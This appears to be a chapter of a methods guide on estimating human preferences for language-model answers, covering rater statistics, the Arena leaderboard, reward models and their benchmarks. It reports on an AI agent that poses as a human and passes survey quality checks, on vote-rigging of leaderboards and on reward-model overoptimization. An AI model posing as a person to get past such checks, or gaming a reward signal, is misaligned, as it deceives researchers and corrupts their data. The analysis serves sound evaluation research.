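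The penalty also appears outside fiction. In an experiment described in *CHIWORK 2025 Workshop on Generative AI Disclosure, Ownership, and Accountability* (2025), 1,970 people rated the same news article, and those who saw a disclosure of AI use rated it lower regardless of the author's stated race and gender. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects.

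Ruben and colleagues varied both the real author and the stated one, so their experiment shows how the two effects compare. Participants rated how much they would like a doctor to respond to them in this way, from 1 to 5:

| Real author | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.86 | 3.45 |
| Physician | 2.79 | 2.60 |

On average, people rated the chatbot's text 0.96 points higher than the physicians' text, but rated text labeled as a physician's only 0.30 points higher than text labeled as a chatbot's. The exact size of the label effect is doubtful because Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who misremembered the stated author, which left 978 people in the physician-label groups but only 476 in the chatbot-label groups. If they had assigned people evenly, many more must have failed the checks when told that a chatbot was the author, so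 the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

The cleanest design is to show some raters the answers with no author named and others the same answers with truthful authorship labels. The label should look like the one forum members would see and appear in the same place, since its wording can affect how people understand it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* used a cheaper design, in which the same people rate a text, learn that AI helped to write it, and rate it again. The second rating may partly reflect what they think the researcher expects.

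Raters may guess that a model wrote an answer even when it isn't labelled. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators recognised the chatbot's replies in 69, 70 and 70 out of 70 cases. This doesn't harm the estimate if forum members would recognise the replies just as easily, but it does if raters are looking for AI only because they know they are in an AI study. To check for recognition, it is safer to ask a separate group, rather than the raters, to guess the author. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, found that people tend to attribute the works they like to human artists, and that ratings and guesses are linked whichever comes first.

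### How many ratings to buy

Suppose the model's true win rate is 55%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing that it differs from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent comparisons needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

In the formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the gap between the true win rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed, so a true win rate of 60% takes only about 190 and one of 52% takes about 4,900. Ayers and colleagues aimed for 200 questions, which they expected to be enough to detect a 55–45 split. By this formula, 200 independent comparisons are enough for a 60–40 split, and collecting three ratings per question would help but still be too few for 55–45. The shortfall made no difference because the result was 78.6%.

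Several ratings of the same pair are not independent, because if one person finds the model's answer better, the next probably will too. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this. It is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between pairs of answers. With m ratings per pair, the evaluator has to multiply the required number of ratings by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five ratings per pair and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2. The evaluator then needs about 1,700 ratings, spread over about 340 questions, to learn as much as from 780 independent ratings.

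For the evaluator with 500 questions, the same correlation gives the following results. Each rating again costs about a dollar.

| Ratings per question | Total ratings | Equivalent independent comparisons | Smallest win rate detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 56.3% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 769 | 55.0% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 938 | 54.6% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1,136 | 54.2% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1,351 | 53.8% |

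A second rating per question is fairly good value, but ratings beyond the third are poor value unless the evaluator wants results for individual questions. Adding new questions is better value, if the forum has them. These figures assume that the 500 questions are a sample of everything members ask. If only these 500 matter, differences between them don't add error, and about 550 ratings are enough to detect a win rate of 55%.

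Evaluators often forget that ratings by the same person are also correlated. If some members of the panel of 25, who judge 20 pairs each, consistently dislike the model's style, so that verdicts by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The 500 comparisons then provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from about four percentage points to between seven and eight. With 100 members judging five pairs each, the margin would be about five points. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect in real data. Accounting for how each rater behaves across items raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 in a dataset on toxic language, and from 40 to 100 in another dataset.

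### When raters disagree

Studies usually report how far raters agreed, because readers take agreement as a sign of quality. The simplest figure is the percentage of cases in which two raters gave the same verdict, but some of that agreement is luck. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the two most common statistics for more than two raters, correct for it in roughly this way:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

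A result of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha can also count close ratings on a scale as partial agreement, while the usual kappa counts them as complete disagreement. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for correctness and were unanimous on 55.8% of them. Alpha was 0.69, but kappa was lower because the raters often split between 1 and 2.

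Correcting for chance can produce a low statistic even when raters usually agree, if one verdict is very common. If two raters agree on 85% of pairs and each picks the model's answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and the statistic is 0.70. If they agree just as often but each picks the model's answer 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and the statistic drops to 0.17. Something similar happened in *TS-Skill* (2026). As the models writing its test questions improved, alpha fell even though the share of questions that at least 80% of reviewers accepted rose from 87.9% to 97.1%. An evaluator should therefore report the plain percentage of agreement alongside alpha.

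On questions of taste, raters may agree little because their preferences differ. If 60% of members prefer the model's answer on every question, two random members will agree 52% of the time, exactly as often as chance predicts, so alpha is zero. Nobody has made a mistake, and the win rate is still 60%. In PRISM, people with different backgrounds preferred different replies even when they asked models practically the same question, such as whether God exists. No model pleased a majority either. The best model for American participants won only 45% of the time when shown with three others, though chance would give it 25%.

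The evaluator can separate differences in taste from carelessness by showing each rater a few pairs of answers again several days later, in the opposite order. If people agree with their own earlier choices 85% of the time but with one another only 60%, most of the disagreement comes from taste. If they contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict others, they are either guessing or can't see much difference between the answers.

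Agreement also depends on what the raters compare. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that people agreed more when the systems were very different. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that agreement varied widely from item to item within the same benchmark. Discarding the pairs that split the raters would raise alpha but also remove the questions that divide the community.

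### Careless raters and raters who use AI

Raters who click at random pull the measured win rate towards 50%. If a fifth of raters do so, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%. Researchers usually guard against this by inserting a few pairs in which one answer belongs to a different question, and dropping anyone who chooses that answer. The share of people who fail such checks varies widely. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, and kept 1,454. In the first of Raj, Berg and Seamans' experiments, 1,342 of 1,440 passed.

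Raters who let a language model answer for them do more damage, because the evaluator is unknowingly paying for an LLM judge. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a text summarisation task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute opinion survey in the summer of 2025 and suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. If raters who answered for themselves were evenly split, and a language model picked the model's answer 80% of the time, these shares would produce win rates of 52% on Prolific and 75% on Mechanical Turk.

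Those figures may overstate how often raters would use AI. Xu and Malkin looked for AI in written answers. Choosing between two texts takes only a click, so a lazy rater has little reason to consult a chatbot and is probably more likely to click at random.

Fully automated respondents are a separate threat. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes surveys while posing as a person, and argued that a coherent answer no longer shows that a human gave it. The agent passed quality checks 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that checks identities, devices and behaviour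 over time.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tried to count such agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on each of the other platforms, and those it flagged looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. Westwood told Retraction Watch, fairly, that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't released the tool. But the study and his own experiment could both be right, because his experiment shows what an agent can do, not how often agents turn up. Agents have also improved since these rates were measured in early 2026, so the low ones may not last.

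Several defences still seem to work, and the first is the choice of platform. Mechanical Turk did far worse than the alternatives in every measurement above, so evaluators should avoid it.

Researchers should also ask raters to explain some of their choices in a sentence or two, and record typing and pasting with the raters' consent. A single paste is weak evidence of AI use, since nearly a third of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted something. The suspicious participants copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or pasted an answer to every open question. Asking people whether they had used AI, while promising that the answer wouldn't affect their pay, identified some more AI users on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific everyone denied it, including those whose logs were suspicious.

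Simple comprehension questions still help screen out people who use AI, even though language models answer them easily. Only 67% of the suspected AI users got Xu and Malkin's question right, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected users may have used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest. Filtering out fast responses wouldn't have caught them, because their median time was ten minutes and everyone else's was six.

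Some obvious measures are less reliable. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Asking people not to use AI is easy, and none of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked were flagged, compared with four of 50 who weren't. That difference is too small to prove much, and some researchers surveyed in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) worry that mentioning AI gives people the idea of using it.

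## Public sites where visitors vote on model answers

Recruiting raters takes time and money, but some websites already collect millions of votes from unpaid visitors on which model's answer they prefer. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Its results are free to read, which makes it the cheapest proxy available. However, visitors only compare models with other models, so the site can't show how a model's answer would compare with a person's.

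### How Arena turns votes into ratings

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, and two models answer it side by side with their names hidden. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the names. Visitors can also pick two named models to compare, but those votes don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the anonymous votes, which gives each model a single rating. The ratings of two models can be compared even if the models were never paired, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

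By mid-2026 the whole site, which also covers images, video and code, had collected over 82 million votes, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 used 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, and Arena (2026) put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so

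win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

and a gap of seven points is a win rate of 51.0%.

| Opponent of Gemini 4 Carbon | Rating | Gap | Carbon's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 20 | 52.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 54.9% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, a small model | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

The leading models are therefore very close. An evaluator who bought one rating for each of 500 questions would fail to detect even the gap between first and fifteenth place about 40% of the time.

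The operators also clean the votes before fitting the ratings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a limit on copies of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and a filter for people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Since May 2026 the rankings have included votes from ordinary chats, one in ten of which Arena turns into a comparison. Those visitors came for an answer rather than to judge models, so they are a little more like forum readers. They favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena estimates and subtracts both biases.

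A new model may also have a rating that comes partly from software. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has published "AutoEval" ratings, which use a reward model's votes until enough people have voted. Arena labels these ratings, so an evaluator can easily avoid them.

### Getting a model tested

A well-known model is probably on Arena's leaderboard already. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lists the requirements for adding others. The leaderboard accepts only "first-party foundation models" that anyone can use, through published weights, a public API or a public service. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it, and its API must stay open for at least 30 days afterwards.

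These terms are stricter than those in the April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which didn't mention "first-party" and let the provider choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model). An evaluator who has given a public model special instructions for an advice forum probably can't get the model listed with those instructions now.

Developers can also test an unreleased model under an anonymous label. Arena gives them the result privately and shares the conversations. LMArena also offers a commercial service to companies, labs and developers, with agreed delivery dates and samples of the feedback. It promises flexible pricing for nonprofits and open-weight models but publishes no prices.

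Visitors write their own prompts, and the public terms provide no way to put the evaluator's 500 questions to them. The evaluator can partly work around this by downloading the votes that Arena releases for research, which include the prompts, and keeping only those that resemble the forum's questions. This leaves few votes per model. If 1% of a release of 100,000 votes concerned personal advice, and those votes were spread equally over 100 models, each model would have 20, since each vote compares two models.

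### Whose votes they are

Arena's voters are self-selected, and many of them work with software. According to Arena (2026), 3,086,586 of the text votes counted in November, or a third, were on prompts about software and IT. This makes the votes much more suitable for estimating ratings on a programming forum than on r/relationship_advice.

On Arena, the person who asks the question also votes on the answers, so a vote is more like a delta on r/ChangeMyView than an upvote. Someone asking about their own landlord knows which answer fits their case, while most forum voters are bystanders. Arena's video leaderboards used to let other people vote on an author's prompt, and reported authors' votes in a separate category. Arena dropped that category in March 2026 because only authors can vote there now.

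Arena's visitors don't see earlier votes, and no answer gains readers by arriving first or rising up a page. In this respect, Arena's votes are closer than a forum score to the individual preference that the evaluator wants to estimate. But the side-by-side layout draws attention to length and formatting, as it does for recruited raters. Visitors also know that both answers come from machines, so a general dislike of AI text cancels out. That dislike could matter a lot on a forum where the other replies come from people.

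### Adjusting for style, and the Llama 4 Maverick episode

If visitors like long, heavily formatted answers, a model can gain rating points by writing more. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It measures how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, and adds these differences to the Bradley-Terry model:

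P(A preferred to B) = σ(a − b + effect of the style differences)

The fit estimates each feature's effect on votes together with the ratings. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a difference of 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and A's extra length and formatting account for 0.25 of that. The remaining 0.16 means that A would win about 54% of the time if the two answers had the same style. Arena now applies this adjustment to text ratings by default, so the win rates in the table above are estimates for answers of matching style, not shares of actual votes.

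When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by Willison, said that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on LMArena, which put it second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version ranked fifth with style control, and that the standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it days later.

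LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers were long and formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to change its policies. Under the current terms, a developer who wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

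Style control explains only a small part of the difference between the two versions. It lowered the experimental model by three places, while the standard model ranked thirty places below it. The experimental version may have given better answers, or voters may have liked things that the four features don't measure, such as emoticons and a friendly tone. Either way, a rating applies only to the exact version that visitors saw.

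An evaluator estimating a forum's votes may not want style control. If the forum's members dislike headers, the ordinary rating is too high for a model that uses them. The adjusted rating is also too high, because it removes the effect of Arena voters' taste without adding the effect of the members' taste. Tastes in style seem to depend on the setting. In August 2025, Arena turned off the adjustment for its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

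### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed criticism of the site, examined two million comparisons and 243 models. It found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only one. It counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025, but none from academic labs.

Publishing the best of several ratings inflates the result, because every rating is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

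The size of the advantage is disputed, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures. Its summary of the simulations gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while a later passage gives about 50 from testing 20. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new visitors vote. It also argued that the difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap.

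Arena is right about the noise, but a company exploits that noise when it picks the best score. The margins on the identical copies were about 21 points either way. With margins that wide, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

| Claimed or estimated advantage | Points | Win rate against an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's estimate, 50 tests | 11 | 51.6% |
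| Luck alone, 27 identical copies | 22 | 53.2% |
| Singh and colleagues, 20 versions | 50 | 57.1% |
| Singh and colleagues, 10 versions | 100 | 64.0% |

A gain of 100 points would therefore need real differences between the versions. Arena thinks it is good if private testing helps companies find their best model. That is reasonable for a company that wants to please Arena's visitors, but awkward for an evaluator interested in a different audience. New votes remove the luck from a rating, but the company still chose the version Arena's visitors liked best.

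Arena first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that this ignored the main problem, that companies can try dozens of models and quietly drop the ones they don't release. Since September 2025, Arena has marked these scores as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. It still lets companies test several private versions and doesn't publish the scores of rejected ones, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to limit the number and publish every score.

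They also argued that the companies whose models appear most often collect the most data about what visitors like. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that this test, ArenaHard, is weak evidence of how people would vote because it has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge. The objection is fair, but training on visitors' preferences probably does help a model win their votes.

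Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### Rigged votes and fragile ranks

Outsiders can also try to manipulate the rankings. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites three recent studies of such attacks, and early work on the site found that hundreds of rigged votes could shift its rankings. This is plausible because if a model has 5,000 votes and wins half of them, about 100 extra wins raise its win rate to 51%. That adds the seven points that separated first place from second in November.

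The attacker first has to recognise the hidden model. Arena discards conversations in which the voter asks for the model's name, but the attacker may still recognise its writing style. The attacker must also wait for the model to appear. Singh and colleagues found that the busiest OpenAI and Google models took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while models from Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. Casting 100 rigged votes would therefore take about 300 comparisons for the busiest models and at least 3,000 for Reka's. Arena's filter for unusual voters makes such attacks harder, but it is unclear by how much.

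Ranks near the top can change even without cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) presents a quick check that estimates how much each vote affects the ranking, removes the few votes that matter most, fits the ratings again, and tests whether the order has changed. On the November leaderboard for software prompts, which was built from more than three million votes, the top two models were one point apart. If the leader had 5,000 votes, removing about 15 of its wins would erase that lead.

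This is a good reason to ignore which model ranks first, but it matters little to an evaluator who uses win rates, since losing those 15 votes moves the estimate only from 50.1% to 50.0%. Arena also shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst positions the confidence intervals allow. Models with overlapping spreads count as tied.

### When to use a voting site

Arena is a reasonable proxy for choosing between public models when the forum's questions and readers resemble Arena's own. A programming forum is the clearest case. Since November 2025, Arena has also had separate leaderboards for fields such as medicine, law and writing, so an evaluator interested in r/legaladvice can check whether two models rank in the same order on legal prompts as they do overall. A model that leads by 100 points is also more likely to stay ahead with a different audience than one that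 leads by seven.

A site with a more varied audience might be a better match. Scale AI, which supplies training data, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025 with voters in more than 100 countries and rankings by region, profession and age group, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). But its voters are also volunteers, who take part to get free access to expensive models.

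Votes on these sites are a poor guide to how a forum would rate a model's answers if the forum has strong tastes of its own, such as a preference for jokes or first-hand experience, or if the model has custom instructions. They also can't provide the model's win rate against human answers, even if it has a wide lead over other models.

Arena is probably best used to shorten a list of models before paying for a better comparison. Evaluators with ten candidate models could drop those that trail the leader by more than 100 points, unless they have a particular reason to think the forum would like them. If three models remained, comparing each with human answers on all 500 questions would cost about $1,500 at a dollar a rating, instead of $5,000 for all ten.

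## Reward models as stand-ins for human raters

Arena compares models only with one another. A reward model can score any text, so an evaluator can use one to compare a model's answers with human answers. Many reward models are free to download, and some of the best run on one graphics card. But it is hard to know whose preferences the scores represent.

### How developers build them

Developers mainly use reward models to train chatbots. People can't read every answer a chatbot writes during training, so a reward model scores the answers instead, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

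Most reward models have the same design as a vote predictor, but a general reward model learns from comparisons on many kinds of request, including coding, mathematics and safety, rather than from communities' votes.

Those comparisons can also come from automatic checks or from other language models (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*), so a reward model may reflect another model's opinions as well as people's. The choice of data also affects what a reward model is good at. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, one dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, another helped most with factual accuracy, and a mixture of the two did best on average.

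*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) points out that scalar reward models, which output only a number, can't explain why one story is better than another. Generative reward models write text. A typical one reads the question and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and names the better answer, though some give only the verdict. Generative reward models have usually had extra training on comparisons, while an LLM judge simply follows a prompt. *EnGRICH* adds human-written critiques to that training.

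*UniCreative* (2026) argues that comparing two texts suits creative writing better than scoring each one separately. Its generative model matched 80.7% of the preferences in a writing test, while the best models that don't write out their reasoning matched about 78%. The gain is small, and the generative model is much slower. An evaluator who uses a generative model should also run every pair in both orders, as *EnGRICH* did.

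### Reading the scores

Suppose a scalar reward model gives these scores to answers from an advice forum:

| Question | Model's answer | Human answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord keeps a deposit | 4.1 | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| A friend skips a wedding | 2.6 | 1.1 | +1.5 |

The model's answer about the landlord has a higher score than its answer about the wedding, but only the wedding answer outscores the human answer to the same question. The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so training doesn't make scores comparable between questions. Zero has no special meaning either, so a negative score doesn't mean an answer is bad.

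The unit is also unreliable. A difference of 1 should mean a 73% preference, but the training labels usually record only which answer won, and a reward model trained on them can be far too confident. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, corrected for this by rescaling their reward models' scores. They also shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting language model's answers averaged zero. Without rescaling, a lead of 1.5 on one reward model can't be compared with a lead of 1.5 on another.

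An evaluator can fix the unit with a few hundred human comparisons, by fitting one number, k, in

P(model's answer preferred) = σ(k × difference in scores)

If answers that score 2 points higher win only 62% of the human comparisons, instead of the 88% that the raw scores imply, k is 0.25. The win rate is the average of the rescaled probabilities over the 500 questions. An evaluator with no human comparisons can count how often the model's answer scores higher than the human one, because that count doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

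### Tests in which one answer is right

*RewardBench* (2024) became the most widely used test of reward models. It pairs a good answer with a bad one for prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, and counts how often the reward model scores the good answer higher. Reward models eventually scored so well that Malik and colleagues built a harder version, on which the leading models score at least 20 points lower.

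RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% of them are previously unused requests that people typed to a chatbot. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average, 84.1%.

| Domain | What makes an answer wrong | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | It contains a factual error | 84.6 |
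| Precise instruction following | It breaks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | The result is wrong | 77.6 |
| Safety | It handles a possibly harmful request badly | 96.7 |
| Focus | It strays from the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | It is a wrong answer to a question with several right ones | 81.2 |

The Ties category comes closest to testing taste. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and doesn't score "red" far above "green". But a forum may well strongly prefer one acceptable answer to another, and the evaluator needs the reward model to predict that preference.

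Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Most of the seven benchmarks have checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The result is therefore good evidence that RewardBench 2 identifies reward models that can find correct answers, but much weaker evidence that it identifies ones that can judge advice or fiction.

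The scores predicted training results less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results, while some with top scores did badly because they had been built on a different base model from the one being trained. RewardBench 2 is still used, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which left out the Ties questions.

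### Tests against votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares reward models with real votes. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 Arena comparisons in which 6,120 people judged answers from 20 models. The paper measures how often each reward model agreed with a vote, excluding ties, and how closely its ranking of the 20 models matched the voters' ranking.

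| Method | Agreement with votes | Correlation with the voters' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Baseline that goes by length alone | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

Athene-RM-70B agreed with voters more often than any other reward model, and five of the 13 reward models did worse than the length baseline. The low percentages partly reflect disagreement among voters. If 65% of visitors would prefer one of two answers, even a perfect predictor would agree with only 65% of votes. Each comparison has a single vote, so the data doesn't show how close 66.6% is to the best possible figure.

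The last row is the most useful for an evaluator. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest agreement of all but ranked the 20 models almost as the voters did. A reward model that is mediocre on single answers can still rank models decently, because its errors on individual pairs can cancel out over thousands of comparisons if they don't consistently favour particular models. This ranking was fairly easy, though, since the models ranged from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o. Every answer was also machine-written, so the result doesn't cover comparisons with human answers.

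Reward models' errors about length don't cancel out, because some models always write more than others. When voters had chosen the shorter answer, Athene-RM-70B matched their choice only 55.8% of the time, and three other reward models did so less than 40% of the time. A general reward model is therefore likely to overrate a model that writes much longer answers than the forum's members do.

Frick and colleagues also tested the effect of training with reward models. They used each of nine reward models to choose among 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to 8,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of choices, put the nine copies on Arena, and collected 12,190 votes. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 1,216, against 1,178 for the original, which is a win rate of about 55%. Four copies scored slightly below the original, though the differences were within the margin of error.

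Among these nine reward models, those that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to do worse on Arena. Agreement with Arena votes best predicted success, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The result is still a good reason to test a reward model on votes from people like those it is supposed to represent.

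### Tests on matters of taste

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of texts without obvious errors. Twenty language models wrote texts in genres from poetry to advertising. The researchers removed texts with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

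| Type of model | Number tested | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest result in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Prompted LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |
| Generative reward models that reason first | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3% and 81.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the first two averages are very poor. The paper's summary lists 81.8% for generative reward models, but only one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored that, and only on the English pairs. The other two generative models scored 62.5% and 56.8% in English, and one of the scalar models scored 62.6%. The evidence that written reasoning helps therefore comes mostly from one model. LLM judges that reason at length did no better than other LLM judges, and in *LitBench* reasoning made a trained predictor worse.

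Some details in *Beyond Correctness* are also shaky. The paper describes reward models as wildly unstable across genres because one scalar model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%. Those percentages match 2 and 9 right answers out of 11, so the sample was probably tiny. Two scalar models also have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem undermines the main finding that most reward models are poor judges of creative writing.

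Xia and colleagues got a similar result in *StoryAlign*, which tests whether a model can pick the preferred story out of four. The eight reward models that gave scalar scores were right between 14.9% and 49.7% of the time, and the best existing model of any kind was GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, at 66.3%. The comparison may somewhat overstate GPT-4o's advantage, because four other language models first chose most of the preferred stories by vote, and people then checked the choices. A score well below 25% means that a reward model agrees with the annotators less often than random guessing would. A bias towards machine-written stories would cause this whenever a person wrote the preferred one. Xia and colleagues' own model, trained on about 100,000 story pairs, reached 75.0%.

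The same family of scalar reward model appears in all of these tests, and its results show how little a good score on one kind of question says about another:

| Test of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | The right choice | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly a correct, safe or relevant answer | 73.1% | About 25% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | The answer that an Arena visitor chose | 62.4% | 50% |
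| *Beyond Correctness*, English | The text that annotators found more creative | 53.1% | 50% |
| *StoryAlign* (version 0.2 of the model) | The preferred story of four | 31.0% | 25% |

One likely reason for the drop is that, in a test with right answers, the reward model can succeed by detecting errors, which nearly everyone agrees are bad. Detecting errors doesn't help it choose between two answers that have none.

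Tastes also differ between groups, and a general reward model learns an average. Suppose 55% of the people who supplied its training data prefer a serious reply to a joke, while 80% of a forum's members prefer the joke. A perfectly trained reward model would estimate a 55% chance that the serious reply is preferred, so it would always rank that reply above the joke, and more data from the same people wouldn't change this.

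*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by predicting average preferences. It tests whether reward models can choose the answer that suits a particular user. The best models reached 70% to 75% accuracy without knowing anything about the user, because some personal wishes, such as a clear structure, are common to most people. A model that also received the user's own criteria reached 98% to 99%. The gap is probably larger than it would be for a real forum, because the model received the same criteria that determined the right answers. But it suggests that an evaluator should look for a reward model that can use a description of the community, or train a predictor on the community's votes.

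### What happens when the score becomes the target

So far, the reward model has only scored answers that were produced independently of it. Its errors become more serious if a developer trains a model to raise the score, or generates several drafts of each answer and keeps the highest-scoring one. Both methods favor better answers, but they also favor answers that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its choices. They then selected answers that scored highly on a small reward model, or trained a model to produce them, and checked how the large model scored those answers. The large model's score rose at first but later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. They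 called this overoptimization.

For selection, known as best-of-n, they measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the language model's ordinary ones. This distance, called the KL divergence, depends only on the number of drafts, n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

With 16 drafts, it is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, the unit for divergences that use natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the divergence, the average true score rises by

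gain = d × (α − β × d)

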